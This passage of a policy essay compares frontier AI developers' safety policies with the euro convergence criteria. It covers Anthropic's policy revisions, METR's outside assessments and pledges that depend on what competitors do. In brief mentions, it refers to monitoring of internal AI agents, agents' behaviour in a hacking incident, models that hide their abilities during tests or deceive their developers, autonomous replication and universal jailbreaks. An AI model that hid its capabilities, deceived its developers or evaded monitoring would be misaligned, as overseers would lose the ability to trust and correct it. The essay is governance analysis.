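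The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but Anthropic did not tell the public how close the result was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Lithuania missed its limit by a similarly small margin, but the Commission and the ECB published both its figure and the limit, so anyone could see how narrow the miss was and argue about whether the rule was sensible.

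The August report is the clearest evidence in the episode against letting the developer declare that the condition is met. As expected, the version that outsiders could read leaned slightly in the company's favour. The report is also evidence that the system had some strength, because Anthropic had written down the less favourable assessment and then gave it to an outside evaluator, who criticised it in public.

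METR's work may have influenced the November declaration, but the order of events leaves this unclear. Three days before METR published, Anthropic warned that it might be about to meet the threshold, and five days after, it declared the threshold met. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it presumably knew the conclusions before publication. Its own published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times in a September system card to about 1.7 times in a later one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

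### Evidence that only the assessor can see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions without most of the supporting evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying the details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

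The reason is plausible, because an explanation of how one company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, and people worried about the speed of AI development should not want that either. But without it, the public has to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

As Greece showed, an independent assessor who works from the pledger's figures can be no more accurate than those figures. METR was better placed than Eurostat in 2000 in that it could question the people who produced the data. But it relied entirely on Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. There is no sign that Anthropic gave METR false figures, but if it had, METR would have had few ways to find out and readers would have had no way to do so.

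The terms of METR's access were improving quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For the November assessment, METR had far more data, kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose where redactions mattered. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also agreed in October to give METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems.

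Anthropic volunteered most of this access. Williams and Freund wrote that the February policy required a third party to review a risk report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic judged it significantly redacted. They read "highly capable" as a very high bar, met only by a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. Anthropic argued that no established organisations existed to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to use such organisations would help to create them, and that until then Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

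### What outsiders can see at other developers

Nobody outside OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published a comparable measurement of how much AI is accelerating research at either company. METR has piloted risk assessments with both companies, and with Meta and Amazon. It also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and briefly investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These projects gave outsiders a view of particular systems and events, but METR lists an assessment of research acceleration only for Anthropic.

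Data on released models is a poor substitute for internal data. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the Mythos models were a one-time jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less likely. An outsider watching another developer's releases could miss a similar acceleration.

Even auditors with full access could not settle every question, because developers rarely make claims precise enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. No settled method exists for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the available tests. An auditor checking a euro candidate,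 by contrast, can apply a set definition of the deficit, even if the country's figures are wrong. Cotra would rather companies published the underlying evidence so many researchers could work out what the standards should be. Her argument applies less to research acceleration, for which Anthropic has at least set a numerical threshold.

Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's report, which would let people the company did not choose see the evidence. But it would leave the other developers unexamined. By contrast, the Commission and the ECB apply the same tests to all five euro outsiders, whether or not their governments want it. METR's reviews have so far exposed Anthropic to criticism that a developer can avoid by not inviting outside reviewers.

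## Who can rewrite the condition

A state outside the euro cannot change the convergence criteria on its own, but a frontier developer can change the policy it assesses its own models against. Anthropic changed its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

### What it takes to change the euro criteria

Article 140 of the TFEU outlines the criteria, including the two years of exchange rate stability. All 27 governments would have to agree to amend it, and every member state would then have to approve the change under its own constitution.

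The figures in Protocol 13 are somewhat easier to change. Article 6 of the protocol (EUR-Lex) lets the Council replace the protocol with new rules if it acts unanimously on a proposal from the Commission. The Council must first consult the European Parliament, the ECB and a committee of senior finance officials. Sweden could therefore veto stricter criteria, but it would need the support of the Commission and all 26 other governments to get easier ones. The margins for inflation and interest rates are still the 1.5 and 2 percentage points that governments agreed at Maastricht.

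EU governments have been more willing to change how they apply the criteria. In 1998 they admitted Belgium and Italy despite their debts, and since 2018 the members of ERM II have expected applicants to enter close cooperation with the ECB's banking supervision first. Neither change required amending the treaty, but no candidate could have made either one alone, and the second made joining harder.

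Because these rules are so hard to change, their faults also persist. The inflation limit can depend on countries outside the euro, as it did on Sweden and Poland when Lithuania failed in 2006 and on Denmark in 2026. Comparing candidates with the euro area they want to join would arguably make more sense, but a single government could block the change.

### How Anthropic amends its policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose any changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company briefs on its risk assessments. The Trust cannot veto changes, and no government, customer or rival has to agree to them.

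Anthropic must publish each new version with a list of what has changed. Version 2.2 required publication before a change took effect, while version 3.4 also allows it on the same day. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes the framework it publishes under the law to give its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require the developer to get anyone's permission for the change. Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with SB 53.

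The table lists the main changes to the policy since its first version in September 2023. Whether a change made the policy looser or stricter is a matter of interpretation.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication no longer triggers safeguards; more time between full assessments | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; Anthropic must argue that a model is safely below each threshold |
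| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports, which can cover unreleased models; public safety roadmap |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Research threshold loses its fixed historical yardstick | Research threshold gains a second route, the replacement of all research staff |
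| 3.2, late April 2026 | – | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons requires a more capable model | The same threshold covers less destructive weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold becomes harder to reach; fewer staff must receive the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy. But most of the stricter changes since 2025 require the company to write or disclose something, or to let someone review it. The most important looser changes removed duties to secure a model or to stop training.

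### The changes before the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's original policy treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help, as a reason for stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out the threat, and that it no longer thought such a model needed ASL-3 safeguards.

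Version 2.0 also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. An unclear result now counted against the company, which is why it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. This made the policy stricter, although outsiders can check a score on a fixed test more easily than an argument.

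The next two changes came shortly before that decision. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have needed tests for level 4 by the time it had a level 3 model. It dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, seven weeks before it released Opus 4.

Anthropic reasoned that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so a model might cross the threshold for weapons long before the one for research. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is sensible, but under the old promise the company had to say what would count as the next danger before it had a product that might qualify. In May 2025, Anthropic still planned to describe the level 4 safeguards in "a future update". As Williams and Freund point out, version 3.0 dropped the requirement for these safeguards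 before Anthropic had clearly defined them.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Until then, the only insiders the standard excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders compromised by a foreign state and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

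Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to build weapons. It said they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument may be right, but it does not rely on any event of that spring, so Anthropic could have made it when it first wrote the standard.

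In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky describes confusion within Anthropic about what the standard required. Some people thought that even technical staff with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower bar even without its new limits on outgoing data. Version 2.2 adopted the reading that the company could meet in time. A euro candidate with a deficit of 3.2% of GDP would have the same power over its own condition if it could raise the deficit limit to 3.5% a week before its assessment.

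### How the research threshold moved

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research three times since February 2026: first in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), five weeks later in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and again in version 3.4.

| Version | What reaches the threshold | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower threshold | A model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | A junior job |
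| 2.2, higher threshold | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Twice the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0 | A model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Twice the pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 | Models that could replace all research staff, or a doubling of progress that AI plausibly explains | Twice the pace expected without significant help from AI |
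| 3.4 | The same two routes | Twice that pace, and also twice the fastest sustained pace without such help |

Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. Under version 2.2, a model that could do a junior researcher's job would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to producing such a case, although its risk reports may include some of the same material. A model could plausibly do a junior researcher's job well before AI doubled the pace of progress, so removing the lower threshold also removed an early warning.

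The higher threshold originally had a number attached. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year, the efficiency of algorithms 2.8 times, and the gains from improvements after training 3 times. Multiplying these gives the yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines all three:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 = 35.3, or roughly 35.

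Two years of such progress in one year would mean 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The estimate was rough, but the baseline was a fixed period in the past, so outsiders could make their own estimate and compare. Version 3.1 replaced that baseline with the pace Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Nobody can observe that pace, because AI is already contributing.

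Version 3.4 added a second baseline, which made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a developer's fastest sustained progress without AI's help was 10 points a year on some index of capability. Progress has since become harder and would now be 5 points a year without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. That counts as double the expected rate under version 3.1, but under version 3.4 progress would have to reach 20 points a year. Anthropic also replaced "could lead" with "seems likely to lead" in the requirement that the trend lead to further acceleration.

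Anthropic explained that AI which only offsets a slowdown may keep progress steady without making it faster. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the company acknowledged that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". That is a good reason for the change, but the timing was convenient, because a month later Anthropic published a risk report that put the acceleration just below a factor of two. Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, despite the stricter wording.

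The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons has become easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. In February 2026 it covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team build weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds.

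### How the commitment to pause disappeared

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling its models or delay their release if its ability to scale exceeded what its safety procedures could handle. Version 2.2 set out the steps for level 3. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company could use temporary measures, and if those were inadequate, it would delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would monitor any new model in training, and if that model became as capable as the first, it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

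Version 3.0 contains no such general promise. Anthropic lists the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. At the next level, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop theft by state-backed hackers, which Anthropic now recommends for the industry. The policy still contains a few promises to delay. Since version 3.1 it has also mentioned pausing in situations those promises do not cover, and in version 3.4 Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

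The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2. Anthropic left this change off its published list of the most notable changes in that version.

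Anthropic's board changed the company's safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic can now train a model that the old policy would have forbidden and still comply with the new one. Sweden would have needed the consent of every other member state to change its duty to adopt the euro. Without that consent, the duty remains in the treaty.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also loosened some parts of their policies and tightened others. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list and left it to the company's other rules. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI made the framework stricter by giving AI self-improvement its own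 category and naming new areas to investigate, such as models that hide their abilities during tests.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version dropped those intervals but added recommended security levels for the thresholds and a first approach to models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

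OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion five months before Google DeepMind began tracking manipulation. Both decisions may be defensible, but each company decided for itself what to track. The euro candidates all face the same tests, and none of them can drop a test it has come to consider less important.

### The case for revising

Karnofsky says the main purpose of version 3.0 was to correct design flaws. He thinks a rigid commitment helps only if its author predicted the future well enough. Otherwise, it can force a company to work on the wrong things. He worries, for example, that the focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

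The policy's higher levels were worse, because nobody had considered what a company could achieve when setting them. Karnofsky cites research in which RAND, a think tank, says that security against the best-resourced states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. He argues that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as a runner does better by trying to beat a personal record than a world record.

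The euro's inflation limit supports part of his argument. Judging a candidate against countries outside the euro is plainly odd, yet the rule has survived for decades because changing it requires unanimity. AI changes much faster than monetary policy, so a safety policy that was as hard to change would probably be outdated within a year or two.

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It could keep the commitment and pause, and fall behind its rivals. It could keep the commitment and invoke the escape clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add new forms of transparency. They disliked the change at first, but came to prefer the third option because they thought an honest policy was better than one the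 company wouldn't follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

The argument is convincing about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, but it does not settle whether the company should have made the promise in 2023, or what it owes people who believed the promise.

### Who relied on the promise

Some of the strongest critics agree that the old policy had to be abandoned. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise. But both argue that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is the right decision.

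In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, Habryka writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Most of those conversations were private. In a public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and accused the critic of not having read it.

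Hubinger now says he was describing where the policy's lines were, not promising that they would never move. He adds that he always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation, which now looks very unlikely. Habryka answers with the analogy of a website that assures a user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy under a clause that allows it to, and shares them. The assurance was accurate at the time, but the user had asked what would happen to the messages.

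Habryka has the stronger argument in this exchange, because the critic asked what Anthropic would do. Karnofsky and Drake Thomas, who both work at Anthropic, also concede much of the point. Karnofsky writes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Thomas says that the company's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He calls this "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism.

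It is harder to show how much the promise affected what people did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, suggested that Anthropic had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Mowshowitz records that Thomas, in reply, accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. But Thomas said it was meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such commitments could work.

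Habryka also estimates that around 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding went into plans built on conditional commitments, including work on the tests that would trigger them. Another participant in the discussion thought this was an overstatement. Habryka says people also made bad strategic decisions because they believed Anthropic could keep state-backed hackers out. But someone who had discussed that level of security with funders and policy groups had never heard them mention Anthropic's policy. There is good evidence that people believed the promise, but much weaker evidence that it changed the field's direction.

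### What a promise is worth if its maker can change it

Mowshowitz concludes that at Anthropic "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and would prefer its employees to say they are "intending" to do something. His conclusion goes a little too far, because a published intention can still change what a company does. Karnofsky, for example, thinks the old policy changed how Anthropic protected against jailbreaks.

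Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and the revision took a year of hard work. But version 2.2, which eased a requirement the company was about to face, came six weeks after version 2.1.

He also says, less helpfully for his side, that he would have argued for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later revisions as dishonourable. So the original policy was so ambitious partly because he expected to be able to change it. Readers who took its ambition as a measure of how far Anthropic would bind itself were mistaken, and the company benefited from their mistake.

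Karnofsky would like the policy to be somewhat hard to revise, though easier than it was this time. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he writes. But outsiders have no vote on Anthropic's policy, and often cannot see the evidence they would need to judge a change. As Mowshowitz points out, the only thing enforcing the commitments was that people would get angry if the company broke them. If people stopped objecting to looser commitments as such, Anthropic would have less reason to honor a promise that became hard to keep.

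## Pledges that wait for competitors

When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, it retained some narrower promises to delay that depend on what other developers do. Every developer could make promises like these and keep them all without anyone slowing down.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as an answer to a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they could reach together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

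Appendix A of version 3.4 covers three scenarios. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Condition | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and no competitor will soon | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
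| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

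Anthropic judges all three conditions itself. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, and no outside body has to confirm those decisions. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

Neither promise to delay covers the situation that worries people most, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic left that case out on purpose, because it thinks pausing then would do more harm than good. The promises also lapse if Anthropic can't tell whether a competitor is far behind or safe. Suppose a competitor is about six months behind and publishes little about its safety work. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would have no clear evidence that the competitor is far behind and no strong evidence that the competitor is safe.

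The first promise is also harder to trigger than to end. It takes effect only when Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, but it ends once the company "no longer believe[s]" that the lead is significant.

The third promise is the easiest to trigger, because one competitor with one better safeguard is enough. Williams and Freund welcomed it and urged other companies to copy it. But its limit on cost means it will mostly spread cheap improvements. If a rival spent heavily on stopping state-backed thieves, Anthropic would not have to do the same.

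Outside the appendix, Anthropic has made it somewhat harder for itself to use its rivals as an excuse. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose that risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its risk report and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust therefore has more power over this kind of decision than over changes to the policy, which it cannot veto.

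### The starting level

Anthropic's old policy was also conditional. It started from strong safeguards, but an escape clause let the company lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund point out that the starting level changed in February 2026. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

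The table compares the two policies for a model that needs more than Anthropic's existing protections. It leaves out the case of a clear lead.

| What Anthropic knows | Old policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards |
| It cannot tell | Strong safeguards | Its own baseline |
| A competitor is reaching the threshold without them | May lower its safeguards | Its own baseline |

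If Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing, the two policies would lead to fairly similar results. They differ most in the middle row, where a competitor's secrecy keeps Anthropic from knowing, and Anthropic says it will often be in that position. The old policy still bound it to the stronger safeguards in that case, but the new one does not.

Anthropic's baseline includes the ASL-3 protections, so it is not trivial, and the company can do more than it has promised. Under the old policy, it also said that if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

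### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI has kept the older structure. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it may lower its safeguard requirements only if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

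On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's new approach, because OpenAI remains bound even when it is uncertain about a competitor. But the minimum it sets is weak. If a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own safeguards a great deal and still be the more careful of the two. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk may not help much either, since a new model looks less harmful when anyone can already misuse an existing one. OpenAI also confirms and judges for itself whether the conditions are met.

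OpenAI also made a bolder promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Under Anthropic's pledges, a competitor's progress mostly reduces what the company has to do, whereas under OpenAI's charter, a competitor's success would require OpenAI to stop competing. But the charter's promise is also the vaguest of these pledges. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, whether it cares enough about safety and what counts as AGI. A company that believes in its own approach is unlikely to conclude that a competitor is both ahead of it and equally trustworthy. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it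 expected its progress to double, which is at least the sort of news the charter was meant to cover, and OpenAI has gone on competing.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 contained a looser condition. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless every relevant developer applies them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but did not specify how many developers or how similar their frameworks would have to be. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

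Meta put the comparison with competitors into its thresholds. In its framework of the same month, a model's risk level depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If criminals could get the same help from another company's model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable the outcome and might not reach the threshold. Meta would then have no safeguard to lower and no exception to announce, so this is the hardest of these conditions for an outsider to notice in use.

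### How everyone can keep the promise while nobody acts

Suppose five developers each promise to adopt strict safeguards once they have strong evidence that the other four will. They would all keep the promise if all five adopted the safeguards, but also if none did, because then no developer would have had the evidence that obliged it to act.

Each developer either acts or does not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A developer breaks its promise only if the other four act and it does not, so a promise is broken in only five of the 32. If no developer moves before its condition holds, only two outcomes are possible: all five act together, or none do. The promises do not favour the first outcome over the second, even if each developer knows that the others have made the same promise and believes them.

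Imperfect evidence makes things worse. Suppose all five really are willing, and an outside assessor checks each of them, but each has only a 0.8 chance of passing because safety is hard to demonstrate. If the results are independent, the chance that all five pass is:

0.8⁵ = 0.33, or about one in three.

A single failure releases everyone else. To get a 90% chance that all five pass, each would need about a 98% chance of passing.

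Without a shared assessor, each of the five developers has to judge its four rivals for itself. That makes 5 × 4 = 20 judgements. If each had an independent 80% chance of coming out well, the chance that all of them did would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The real chance would be higher, since developers read the same published evidence about one another and would often reach the same verdict. But the outcome still depends heavily on whether competitors share a standard and somebody to apply it.

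Anthropic's second scenario is easier to satisfy in one respect than the condition modeled here, because it counts only competitors that have a highly capable AI model or will soon have one. With two such competitors, the chance of satisfying it is 0.8² = 0.64, and that chance falls as more companies catch up.

Anthropic's condition is also harder because no common standard exists. The company accepts that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

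### Why a euro candidate need not wait

The euro has had a common standard and common assessors since before the first countries adopted it, so a state with a derogation can qualify on its own. Bulgaria joined in January 2026 while five others stayed out, without having to predict what Sweden or Hungary would do. Twenty countries already used the currency, so Bulgaria had no reason to fear going first. A country that adopts the euro before its neighbours does not lose customers or influence to them, as an AI developer that pauses alone may lose them to its rivals.

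A candidate's inflation limit and its admission to ERM II still depend on others, but no state can delay adopting the euro on the grounds that other candidates have not yet acted.

The founders' position was more like that of the AI developers, because as long as a majority of states had to qualify before the currency could start, states that lagged could hold up those that were ready. The treaty's default date solved this by letting the currency start with whichever states had qualified.

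### Would competitors slow down if others did?

In February 2026 Karnofsky rejected the idea that AI developers were in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does best by racing while the other slows down, but both would rather slow down together than race together. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by anyone else as an opportunity rather than a warning.

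That fact alone would not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because there too a player gains by racing while the other slows. His objection works if those companies would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down. The table shows three ways a developer might rank the outcomes.

| Situation | Outcomes, from best to worst for the developer | What could get it to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Both slow; it races alone; both race; it slows alone | Evidence that the other will slow |
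| Prisoner's dilemma | It races alone; both slow; both race; it slows alone | A penalty for racing |
| Unwilling competitor | It races alone; both race; both slow; it slows alone | Compulsion, or a change of mind |

A competitor-contingent pledge works well only in the first situation. In the second, it needs something to stop a company from breaking its word. In the third, the competitor has no reason to make the pledge, perhaps because it doubts that AI is dangerous or because a joint slowdown would leave it stuck behind the leaders. One such company near the frontier is enough to stop Anthropic's second scenario from ever applying.

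Public statements since then suggest that at least some leading developers are not opposed to slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the hacking incident involving Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own model training and that developers "may have to pace" AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that survival required developers to coordinate on slowing down. These statements don't bind the companies, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things as one in an assurance game. Karnofsky's claim was also about only some companies, so statements from leading developers do not refute it.

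Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but argue that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation, since a law can bind a company that would never volunteer. In March 2026 they thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Karnofsky thought that sufficient regulation did not look likely, which may explain why Anthropic did not rely on it. But regulation is more necessary when a competitor is unwilling to act voluntarily.

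Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would test the objection by pausing. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause gives up less than an open-ended promise because it can end, and it would produce better evidence about the other side than any public statement. But learning how China had responded would take a good deal of time, and Karnofsky worries that people would see a pause as a false alarm while the evidence of danger remained unclear.

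Another disagreement is about how much a careful company loses by falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company can do most to improve the industry's practices when it leads, partly because competitors copy practices that attract recruits. He concedes that it can still do this to some extent from behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, which isn't worth it if the best current practices are still inadequate. If he is right, a company that pauses alone loses less than Anthropic assumes in its policy.

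Karnofsky's objection is a good reason not to promise to pause alone whatever the circumstances, but a weaker reason to expect a joint slowdown to fail, particularly after what developers said in the second half of 2026.

### Support for a joint slowdown, and the lawsuit

By June 2026, Anthropic had publicly raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that companies could verify. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent one.

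On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

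On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers "must slow the pace" of improving their models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

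The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. A pledge that depends on what competitors do is hard to classify, because one company writes it alone but it works as a public offer to slow down if the others do. The plaintiffs treat one essay and three public replies as an agreement, and by the same reasoning they could treat several matching pledges as an agreement too.

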